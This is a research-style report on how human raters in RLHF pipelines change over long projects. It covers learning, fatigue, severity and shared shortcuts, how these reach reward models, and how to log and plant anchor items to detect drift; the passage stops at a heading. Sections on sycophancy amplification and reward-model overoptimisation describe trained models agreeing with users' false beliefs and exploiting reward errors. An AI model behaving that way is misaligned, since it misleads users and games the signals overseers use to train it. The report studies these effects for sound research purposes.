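# Rater tenure, rotation and drift in long-running human feedback pipelines

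## How human feedback pipelines work and what can change in a rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' responses. A company shows someone two responses to the same prompt, records which one they judged better, and uses many thousands of these judgments to adjust the model. Companies call the people who do this work annotators, labellers or contractors, and this report calls them all raters.

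Raters often stay on one project for months, and in that time they may get better at the job, tire of it, grow harsher, or learn what the people checking the labels like to see. Tenure is how long a rater has worked on one project, measured in calendar time or items judged. Rotation is the planned replacement of raters, or planned time away from the project. Drift is a lasting change in how the same rater would judge the same item under the same instructions. Anyone running a pipeline has to decide whether a rater with six months' experience is worth more than a new one, but there is little direct evidence. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists how repeated labelling affects a rater's own preferences among the field's open questions. Much of the best evidence comes from examination marking and image labelling.

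### One preference label, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a prompt asks how to freeze cooked rice. Output A is three plain sentences: cool the rice quickly, freeze it the same day, and reheat it until it steams. Output B is longer and friendlier, has headings, and includes advice to leave the pot on the counter overnight to cool, which can cause food poisoning. The rater reads both and picks A. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two outputs, is one preference label.

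Most interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to choose one of six grades, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and to give a written reason of 10 to 50 words. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that they re-read a response in about half of all trials, usually the one they went on to choose, and rarely went back to the prompt. Agreement between raters tended to be higher when they re-read and lower when reading times were long, presumably because hard pairs take longer. Time per item alone is therefore a poor measure of care.

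The company then trains a reward model on the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number, r. The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores output A at 1.8 and output B at 0.7. The difference is 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 75% of the time. The difference is also the log-odds of that choice, log(p/(1 − p)), which here is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. During training, the loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.29 if the rater picked A and about 1.39 if the rater picked B, and training changes the two scores much more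 in the second case.

The formula has no term for who the rater was or when they judged. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists drift during and after labelling among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single reward score. The score can still summarise the labels it was trained on very well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early account from Anthropic, compared score gaps with raters' choices on held-out pairs. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted probabilities closely matched how often raters preferred the higher-scored response. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, they were slightly too close to 50%.

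In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The adjusted model then writes new outputs for the raters to judge. Lambert explains that models differ in how they write, so labels are most useful when they cover outputs from the current family of models. Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's team collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

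The loop is the main reason projects last. Lambert describes a smaller vendor contract, worth around $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches. The first weeks go to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early data. A company that has paid for this calibration has good reason to keep the same raters for the next round.

The items also change during a rater's tenure. In the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply over the batches, and strong preferences became rarer. The Meta team attributed this to improvements in the model, which left raters choosing between two good answers. A rater who seems less decisive in month four may therefore be applying the same standards to closer pairs.

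### Who the raters are, and how companies train, check and pay them

Early projects relied on crowd workers, who pick up tasks on an open online marketplace. Bai and colleagues used Mechanical Turk, where pay is normally by the task, and Upwork, where hourly pay is easier to arrange. They decided which workers to keep by reading samples of their writing, and did not filter on label quality. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) had 56 contractors, paid by the hour after a paid trial, and five of them provided around half the data. When so few people supply so much of the data, a change in one rater can visibly alter the dataset.

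For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The contractors took a screening test, went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Other teams hand the whole job to a vendor with its own staff. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset from Peking University, a Chinese labelling firm supplied 70 full-time raters, chosen from roughly 200 candidates. Each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of an entry test. They worked eight-hour weekdays for about $7 to $9 an hour, compared with a Beijing minimum wage of $3.55. The vendor's reviewers inspected every batch. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of it and accepted the batch only if they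 agreed with 90% of the sample. *Safe RLHF* (2023) also used a vendor rather than crowd platforms, because the team wanted closer oversight, with legal agreements and face-to-face meetings.

The vendor that manages the raters may affect the labels. In the NVIDIA dataset, raters managed by Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while ratings from those managed by another firm, Translated, clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its raters, openly or not, to make stronger judgments, though they add that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

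In-house raters are employees. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using AI agents, used full-time staff and interns who labelled during normal working hours. *Play Favorites* (2025) checked its in-house team's work in three ways. The researchers planted attention checks to catch careless raters, removed anyone who failed repeatedly, and had the work redone. A more expert team labelled 210 items as a reference set. The researchers also measured how often three raters gave the same judgment.

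Specialists are the most expensive raters. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science items, software engineering experience for code and fluency for other languages. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI laboratories, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Applicants interview with an AI system, install time-tracking software and may spend weeks or months on one project. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, puts pay at $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals.

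Working conditions can be much worse than the advertisements suggest. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that median pay was $15 an hour and that 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor says a client sharply cut the time allowed per task, withheld pay for overruns and tripled the workforce partway through the project. This is only one person's account, but it shows how such changes can shift a project's average labels even when no rater's standards change.

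Most of the detailed public accounts of preference labelling date from 2021 to 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found nothing specific in Google's Gemini reports about how the company screened or trained its raters, or how many preference labels it collected. Outsiders know little about how the largest laboratories handle rater tenure today.

### What can change in a rater

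Keep the rice item, and follow an invented rater, Marta, through a long project.

The first change in a new rater is learning, meaning that her judgments get better. In her first week she looks nothing up and picks whichever answer sounds sensible. By the third week she searches for food safety advice before choosing, and she catches mistakes she would have missed before, like the overnight pot.

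Fatigue is a loss of attention or care from continued work, and rest can reverse it. In the seventh hour of a shift, Marta skims output B of the rice item, misses the sentence about the counter and picks B for its friendly tone, though she would have picked A the next morning.

A rater's standards can shift while her attention stays sharp. In March, she might give four out of five to an answer that leaves out how long frozen rice keeps. By August, after reading several thousand answers from steadily improving models, she might give the same answer a two. A week off would not bring the score back to four. When a rater becomes harsher on every item, the change is one of severity. Bai and colleagues raised a similar possibility when the gaps between their models came out smaller than in an earlier experiment. They thought the main cause was probably a change in how the models sampled text, but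 they also noted that their raters had by then got used to better models.

Raters can also learn shortcuts, which are surface features, such as length or a confident tone, that they use instead of judging quality. After a few hundred items, Marta notices that the longer answer with headings usually wins. She starts choosing by appearance and reads closely only when the two outputs look alike. She now quickly picks B on the rice item, whether she is fresh or tired.

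In convergence with reviewers, a rater's labels move toward the preferences of the person who checks them and can correct, reject or reward the work. Suppose the reviewer on Marta's project dislikes answers that open with a safety warning and sends back three of her labels for preferring them. The written instructions contain no rule against such warnings, and Marta still thinks they are useful, but she begins to mark them down. This is useful training if the reviewer understands the task better than she does, but if it is only the reviewer's taste, that taste will spread to every rater the reviewer checks.

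Under the earlier definition, learning counts as drift because it is lasting and the item and instructions have stayed the same, but fatigue does not. Several changes can also happen at once. In her second month, Marta may well be learning about food safety while developing a preference for headings. It is important to distinguish these changes because they have different remedies. A day off will not correct a shortcut a rater has adopted, and replacing a tired rater means losing what she has learned.

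### Accuracy, agreement and self-agreement

Accuracy is how often a rater's judgment matches a reference answer that there is good reason to consider correct. The rice item has such a reference, but a choice between two poems may not. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this as the main difficulty in monitoring preference raters, because two careful people can legitimately disagree, so a mismatch with an expert does not prove a mistake. They calculate that where most pairs are close calls, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful rater from a careless one. Accuracy is easier to achieve on items with firm guidelines. The raters in *Play Favorites* matched the more expert team 91% of the time on average.

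Different raters give the same preference judgment only moderately often, a measure known as agreement. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time in *WebGPT* and 72.6% in the InstructGPT project, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their raters and Anthropic's researchers. A separate InstructGPT group, hired without the screening test, agreed with each other more often (77.3%) than the screened raters did, which is reason to be wary of treating agreement as a measure of skill.

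Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgment to the same item on two occasions. A rater choosing at random between two options would score 50%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least ten points either way, but the raters' standards probably didn't change much in three days. A good part of the inconsistency in preference labels is therefore present before any drift begins. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same useless reply, a verbatim echo of the prompt, at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The researchers were looking for inconsistent cases,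 so this example doesn't show how common they are.

Raters' agreement with each other and their accuracy can move in opposite directions. In the invented figures below, two raters judge 100 pairs in which one output is known to be better. In month 1 they read carefully and make different mistakes. By month 6 both have learned to pick the longer output, which is better about 70% of the time.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
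|---|---|---|
| Both raters right | 64 | 68 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 28 |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement | 68% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Self-agreement would probably rise too, because length doesn't change between readings. A manager who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that the team was performing better than ever.

Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

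kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. If both raters in the table choose the left-hand output half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa for month 1 is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *RideWay*, two human raters agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs, for a kappa of 0.658, while an automatic efficiency score agreed with one of them on 52.2%, for a kappa of 0.179.

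Kappa misleads when nearly all the answers are the same. If two raters each pass 95 outputs in 100 and agree on 92, kappa is only about 0.16, because chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. For this reason *Play Favorites* also reports how often all three raters agreed, which was on 81% of items. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.89. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar labels for each item and dropping items where even those differed widely, so it describes the cleaned dataset better than it describes the raters.

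None of these corrections helps with the month 6 problem, because kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement from shared habit. The difference matters in practice in *BeaverTails*, where the researchers rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement between raters and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers plausibly attribute much of the rise to new instructions, which split one vague judgment of harm into 14 yes-or-no categories. But the raters were also learning the task and working for people who could reject a whole batch. The researchers worried that demanding 100% agreement would build more of their own biases into the data. Better instructions, learning and convergence with reviewers would all raise agreement, and separating their effects would have required reference judgments from someone outside both groups.

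## Working out which changes reach the trained model

A company that collects only pairwise preferences should look first for shortcuts that many raters share, because collecting more labels does not average them out and training amplifies them. Random mistakes from fatigue or carelessness weaken the training signal but rarely reverse it. If raters become stricter overall, their pairwise choices are not affected, but their scores and pass/fail labels are distorted. These differences follow from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B).

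### A general rise in severity cancels out

Take the rice answers again, with output A at 1.8 and output B at 0.7. Suppose that after six months Marta has become harsher and takes 0.5 off everything she reads:

(1.8 − 0.5) − (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.1

She still picks A 75% of the time, so a reward model trained on her choices is unchanged. For the same reason, no number of two-way choices can reveal that she has become harsher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, whatever the sample size. That constant doesn't affect the language model either, since training only compares outputs for the same prompt.

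The cancellation fails when Marta judges outputs one at a time. In a pass/fail task, she passes an output with probability sigmoid(r − t), where t is her standard. If t rises from 1.0 to 1.5, her chance of passing output A falls from 69% to 57%. A company that compares her March and August pass rates would conclude that the model had got worse. Building preference pairs from separate ratings is even riskier. If Marta gave one answer a four in March and an equally good one a two in August, the pair would look like a clear preference for the first.

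A "both bad" option makes comparisons depend on rater severity again. Harsher raters choose it more often, and if the company discards those pairs, it loses comparisons between weak outputs, which probably come from the prompts where the model most needs improvement.

A change in severity also has to apply equally to both answers to cancel out of a comparison. Suppose Marta has become harsher only about answers that leave out how long frozen rice keeps. Her choice doesn't change if both answers leave it out, but if only one does, the whole penalty falls on that answer and the reward model learns the penalty.

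### Random errors shrink preferences towards 50%

Now suppose that a tired rater records the wrong choice on 10% of pairs, whatever their content. A true preference of 75% becomes

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

and the log-odds fall from 1.10 to 0.85. The better output still wins more often, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who attends to each pair with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random. Half of the random picks are right by chance, so a 10% error rate means that the rater ignored a fifth of the pairs. They assume equal care on every pair, but real raters probably skim the long ones. They also warn against judging a rater by the finished language model's performance, because it can be measured only after training and reflects the pooled labels of many people.

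Buying more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it back to 75%. With 100 labels on pairs like this one, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.5, but both estimates centre on 70%. The company also needs about 1.6 times as many labels to tell the weakened preference from an even split as it would at 75%.

A company that knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the correction, where g is the gap learned from the faulty labels:

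true gap = log[(e^g − a) / (1 − a × e^g)], with a = error rate / (1 − error rate)

Correcting log-odds of 0.85 for a 10% error rate recovers the original 1.10. The paper treats the error rate as a setting to tune and includes a proof that overestimating it is harmless. But the proof assumes that one output in every pair is certainly better. If raters sincerely preferred one output 75% of the time and made no errors, a company that assumed a 20% error rate would inflate that preference to 92%.

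The shrinkage matters mainly because it is uneven, with errors shrinking clear preferences the most. Flipping 10% of labels reduces the log-odds of a 55% preference by about 20% and those of a 95% preference by 38%, which narrows the difference between a dangerous mistake and a slightly clumsy sentence. If the shrinkage were even, a company could compensate by lowering the penalty that reinforcement learning normally includes for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues point out that halving every reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty. Small gaps can also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training can be extremely slow when a reward model gives a language model's outputs very similar scores, even if the ranking is perfect.

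In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed random labels in the public Anthropic comparisons from Bai and colleagues and trained two small reward models on the result. For the 86-million-parameter model, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 0.9 points when 10% of labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. But its average score gap had already halved at about 16%, which a team that checks only accuracy would probably miss. The two-billion-parameter model's gap halved at about 33%. By the formula above, reversing 25% of labels should halve any gap, so the formula is only a rough guide to models trained for a single pass over the data.

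The harm to the language model grows faster as the error rate rises. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that below a 30% error rate, a ten-point rise in errors lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same rise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. In one experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a reward model picked the best of 20 summaries, and GPT-5 compared its pick with the language model's default output. The pick won 79.4% of the time with the original labels, 76.4% with 20% of them reversed and 69.1% with 40% reversed. With the corrected training method, the corresponding win rates were 82.8%, 83.2% and 77.5%.

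Companies that skip the reward model face the same problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels. In the same paper, DPO's win rate on the Anthropic dialogues fell from 85.4% to 69.8% when 40% of the labels were reversed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports that DPO's performance drops rapidly when the chance that a label is reversed depends on the features of the outputs.

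Nobody knows how close real datasets are to the steep part of the curve. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, and 39% in the Anthropic comparisons. Wu estimates 10–15% for the Anthropic comparisons, based on how often raters agreed with researchers. Estimates this far apart are a poor basis for a correction, and neither method can reliably tell a mistake from an unusual but sincere preference.

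### Shared shortcuts do not average out

Suppose many raters have come to favour longer outputs, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds that the longer of two outputs is chosen. If the two are equally good, raters choose the longer one sigmoid(0.3), or 57%, of the time. Collecting a million labels would make the estimate of that 57% more precise but would not remove the bias.

The table gives the share of raters who choose the shorter of two outputs under each kind of change.

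| True preference for the shorter output | After a rise in severity | With 10% random errors | With a shared 0.3 for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 55% | 55% | 54% | 48% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 93% |

At a true preference of 75%, random errors and the shortcut are almost impossible to tell apart. The difference shows on pairs that are close in quality, where only the shortcut changes which response wins. It matters more as pairs get closer, as they did in the Llama 2 project, because a length preference that stays at 0.3 then decides more of the choices.

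Averaging across raters reduces bias only when their habits differ. If half the raters favour long outputs and the other half favour short ones equally strongly, the two preferences cancel. If half favour long outputs and the rest have no preference about length, the longer output still wins about 54% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove a habit that every rater shares, whether they all picked it up from one reviewer or all use the same shortcut.

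Shared working conditions could also push raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. In one of their examples, raters produce 20% of labels under strain, and the strain shifts those choices by 15 percentage points, which shifts the dataset as a whole by 3 points. Averaging does not remove that shift, even if each rater errs independently.

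When raters' errors are correlated, the dataset also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. For raters in equal groups of n with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make the reported margins of error more than four times too narrow.

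The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data from raters. Its numbers are illustrative, and most of the evidence it cites on strain comes from content moderation. One prediction directly relevant to tenure is that a rater's preference for unconditional support should grow with their total exposure to distressing material. Only a company with records for each rater could test this. If working conditions are the cause, new raters hired into the same conditions would eventually develop the same preference.

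More elaborate statistics can remove some of these effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises the possibility of adding a separate term for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model. This would help if one rater habitually favored longer responses. But if every rater does, the labels look the same as they would if length were a real part of quality, and distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the group.

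Random errors can also make a reward model favour length when the raters don't. In Wu's experiment, reversing 30% of the labels weakened the evidence about quality, and the correlation between an output's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. If fatigue makes raters err at random, it may therefore cause some of the same bias as raters using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

### Training amplifies a shared preference

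Reinforcement learning can turn raters' 57% preference for longer outputs into a much stronger preference in the trained model. At the ideal end point of training, each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An extra 0.3 of reward for the longer output therefore multiplies its odds by exp(0.3/λ). If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two equally good outputs, the trained model writes the longer one 57% of the time when λ is 1, matching the raters, and 95% of the time when λ is 0.1. Real training stops short of this end point, so the actual increase has to be measured.

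In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved when training amplifies sycophancy, which here means agreement with a user's false belief. The first part of their argument holds for any feature of an output. Training makes a feature more common if, among the starting model's outputs, those with the feature tend to earn higher rewards. (Strictly, the condition uses exp(r/λ) rather than the reward r, so a few outputs with extreme rewards can decide the result.) The effect is largest when the starting model shows the feature about half the time, and it disappears if the model never shows it.

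A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one output agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The direction of training depends on the average log-odds across those pairs, so a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly choose the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly favour agreement. Counting wins can therefore predict the wrong direction.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a false belief and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sycophancy rose on those prompts as the reward model chose from more candidates, and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a reward model's tilt toward or against agreement predicts whether sycophancy will rise or fall. It doesn't show that raters caused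 the tilt, because the experiment did not examine the labels behind those reward models.

Removing a shortcut after the labels have been collected can cause new problems. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a three-billion-parameter model, the model gave shorter answers, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Preventing the shortcut in the labels is safer than relying on a penalty later.

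### The loop between raters and model

Because the same raters then judge the trained model's outputs, a shared preference compounds from round to round. Suppose that half of a model's outputs are long, that raters choose between random pairs with the same 0.3 preference for length, and that the company retrains the model to imitate the chosen outputs. After one round, 54% of outputs are long, and after ten rounds 82% are, even though no rater's preference has changed.

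The shortcut also becomes harder to detect. At the start, half of all pairs contain one long and one short output. By round ten, only 29% do, and the other pairs provide no information about whether raters favour length.

Fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors in predicting raters' judgments. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a large reward model in place of raters over four rounds of labelling and training. The trained model's tendency to exploit mistakes in the smaller, learned reward model shrank with each round, though it never quite disappeared, and pooling the labels from every round worked best. But the simulated raters never changed, and the experiment treated their judgments as the truth. If the raters themselves are wrong, new labels only help the reward model copy their mistakes more closely.

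Raters' tastes may also move towards what they read every day. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which people choose among a model's outputs, the model retrains on the choices, and people's preferences shift slightly towards its typical output. If one type of output starts with a large enough advantage, the model eventually produces only that type, and people come to prefer it. Mixing enough fixed reference data into every round prevents this and leads to the same stable result from any starting point. In the length example, if half of each round's training data came from a fixed set in which half the outputs were long, the share of long outputs would settle at about 54%.

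Wei and colleagues ran their experiments on image and text generators with simulated preferences, and their model describes users of a platform, so their work is not evidence that paid raters drift in this way. A company would find this hard to check in its own data because the outputs and the raters' tastes may be changing at the same time. A rater who chooses long answers more often in August than in March may have changed taste, or may have seen more good long answers.

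## Setting up records and repeated items so that drift can be seen

To tell whether a rater has changed or the outputs have, a company needs comparisons in which only one of them can have changed. Ordinary production data contain almost no such comparisons, because raters rarely see the same pair twice and the model, the instructions and the workforce all change from month to month. The company has to build these comparisons into the project, preferably before the first rater starts.

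### Why a falling quality figure does not show drift

Agreement between raters can fall a long way without any rater changing. If each rater picks the better of two outputs 75% of the time, two raters agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of pairs. If an improved model brings the outputs closer, so that each rater picks the better one only 62% of the time, agreement drops to 53%. The paired outputs in the Llama 2 project also grew closer as the model improved.

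New instructions can have the same effect on accuracy. If a company tells its raters in May to prefer shorter answers but keeps scoring their work against reference judgments from January, the raters who follow the new rule most faithfully will appear to have lost the most accuracy.

Agreement sometimes falls because different people are doing the rating. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell to 39% in a round that added a new rater to two returning ones. The new rater saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the returning raters saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement could have fallen even if neither returning rater had changed how they rated.

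Timestamps can also show whether a drop in agreement coincides with a change in scheduling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of tweets, found that kappa fell in later batches as raters labelled the same tweet further apart in time. The average gap grew from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days by the seventh, possibly because of university deadlines. For tweets that all the raters labelled within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, so high that some may have been conferring.

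Departures also change the average, a problem known as survivorship. Suppose a project starts with 50 raters who are right 90% of the time and 50 who are right 70% of the time. After six months, five of the stronger raters and 30 of the weaker ones have left. Average accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, although nobody has improved. If every remaining rater had meanwhile lost four points, the average would have stayed at about 80%. When the best raters leave for better-paid work, the average can fall even if nobody has got worse.

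### Separating tenure, date and cohort

The obvious next step is to compare raters by tenure. But tenure equals today's date minus the start date, so anyone who knows two of these knows the third. Suppose that

accuracy = constant + a × tenure + b × date + c × start date

Because tenure − date + start date is always zero, adding any number to a and c and subtracting it from b leaves every prediction unchanged, so more data of the same kind cannot determine their values. These invented figures show the problem.

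| Cohort | Accuracy in May | Accuracy in July |
|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 81% | 79% |
| Started in March | 83% | 81% |
| Started in May | 85% | 83% |

Two accounts fit all six figures exactly. In one, a rater's score drops one point with every month of service, which would be a reason to limit tenure. In the other, no rater changes, but the pairs get one point harder each month and each month's recruits are one point better than the last. That would be a reason to find out how the recruiters are getting better raters.

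Only steady trends are impossible to separate in this way. A sudden change is easier to explain. If raters of every tenure drop three points on the day a new instruction comes in, the instruction is the likely cause. An analyst who has only logs can separate steady trends by assuming something about one of them, for instance that recruits are equally good every month.

That assumption can fail within days. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) trained crowd workers to recognise when a news interviewer paraphrases a guest. In one part of the study, which ran for six days in June 2023, workers who joined later took longer over the training and passed fewer of its quality checks. All of them were new, so tenure on the project cannot be the reason. The team could not explain the effect and recruited everyone at once for its later rounds. Perhaps the keenest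 workers on a platform take a new job first. Spotting paraphrases is unlike judging chatbot answers, but a company hiring preference raters through a similar platform could easily have the same problem.

Comparing raters on the same day removes differences in date but not in cohort. In July, the January starters in the table trail the May starters by four points, which could be due to their longer service or to differences in recruitment. Randomly assigning start dates separates these explanations. The company recruits and screens 200 people together, then randomly assigns 100 to start in January and 100 in July. In late July, it gives both groups the same new pairs in the same week, under the same instructions. Because the start dates were random, a difference larger than sampling error must come from the January group's extra six months of service or from something else that happened to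 only one group.

The company therefore has to keep the onboarding the same for both groups and let the July group finish it before the comparison. Departures can also distort the results. If the weaker January starters have left by July, the scores of those who remain will overstate how much six months of work improved them, and some July starters may have found other jobs while they waited. The company can compare the early scores of leavers and stayers to see how serious the problem is, and reduce it by paying leavers to come back for the July pairs. If a six-month wait is unrealistic, the company can randomise shorter delays, or randomise which of two projects each recruit joins first.

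### What to log

Assigning start dates by lottery is of little use if nobody can later tell what each rater saw. The company should store the following with every judgment.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| A permanent code for the rater, linked to start date, recruitment source and leaving date | Following one person across breaks and vendors; studying who leaves |
| When the pair opened and when the rater answered | Same-day comparisons; time per item; length of session |
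| Version of the instructions on screen | Separating obedience to a new rule from drift |
| Model version behind each output, and which output was on the left | Checking whether the pairs have become closer |
| Items the rater had already judged, that day and in total | Separating practice from time on the calendar |
| The reviewer, the correction, and when the rater saw it | Tracing changes that follow feedback |

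The rater's first answer has to stay in the record after a reviewer corrects it. If the correction overwrites it, a rater who has drifted far from the instructions will look perfect in the archive.

The number of items each rater has judged is worth recording because, of two people who started on the same day, one may have judged 2,000 pairs and the other 20,000. The count helps an analyst distinguish the effect of practice from that of time, though imperfectly, since raters who choose to work more probably differ in other ways.

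*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course that applies survey research to labelling, also recommends recording how raters revise their answers and how confident they are. It advises putting items in a different random order for each rater, because one item can shift the judgment of the next towards or away from it. Random order also helps on a long project if it mixes two models' outputs throughout, because a change in a rater's standards then affects both about equally and distorts the comparison between the models less than it distorts either model's score.

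### Building and hiding anchor items

An anchor item is a fixed pair of outputs with a fixed reference judgment, so a change in a rater's score on anchor items can't come from new outputs. To make anchors, the company takes a random sample of real pairs from several model versions and asks several experts who don't supervise the raters to judge them independently. Pairs on which nearly all the experts agree can become anchors. One expert is not enough, because people often judge the same pair differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in early work on summarisation, researchers and raters agreed only about 77% of the time.

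Some of the repeated items should be hard to rate, because a check that nearly everyone passes can catch a rater who has stopped reading but not one whose standards have changed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two model responses were, with some identical pairs mixed in as a check. They gave the identical pairs the top score 46 times out of 48, although their scores for similarity of meaning on ordinary pairs correlated at only 0.445.

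Precision depends on the number of anchors. At 85% accuracy, 200 anchors give a margin of error of about five points, and 20 give about 16. If a rater judges 100 pairs a day and 5% of them are anchors, 200 anchors take 40 working days. A six-month comparison is therefore between two eight-week periods, which also prevents one bad day from deciding the result.

The company hides the anchors by giving them a new identifier each time they appear, the same layout as other pairs, and a random left-right order. It should not tell raters how they did on individual anchors, because that would teach them the answers.

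Raters may recognise anchors. A rater who notices a memorable detail, such as the pot on the counter in the rice pair, will probably remember it. She can then repeat her old answer or take special care, so her anchor score will stay high even if her ordinary work gets worse. Dull pairs therefore make better anchors than memorable ones. A rater who spends much more or much less time on anchors than on ordinary pairs of the same length has probably learned to spot them.

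Anchors leak when raters discuss them in a group chat or a vendor uses them to train recruits. A leak shows up when new recruits do better on old anchors than on unused ones of similar difficulty. This check requires the company to hold back a reserve of unused anchors from the start and release it a little at a time.

Even well-kept anchors go out of date as facts change, the company rewrites its instructions, or an old model's style begins to stand out among current outputs. Every few months, a new expert panel should judge the set again without seeing the old reference judgments. The company then retires the anchors whose answers have changed and recalculates the earlier scores without them. If it only swapped in new anchors, a difference in difficulty would look like a change in the raters. Most of the set should stay the same at each update, because rating models with a time term require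 overlap. Including some pairs matched for length and tone helps with later checks on whether raters use those features as shortcuts.

### Spacing hidden repeats

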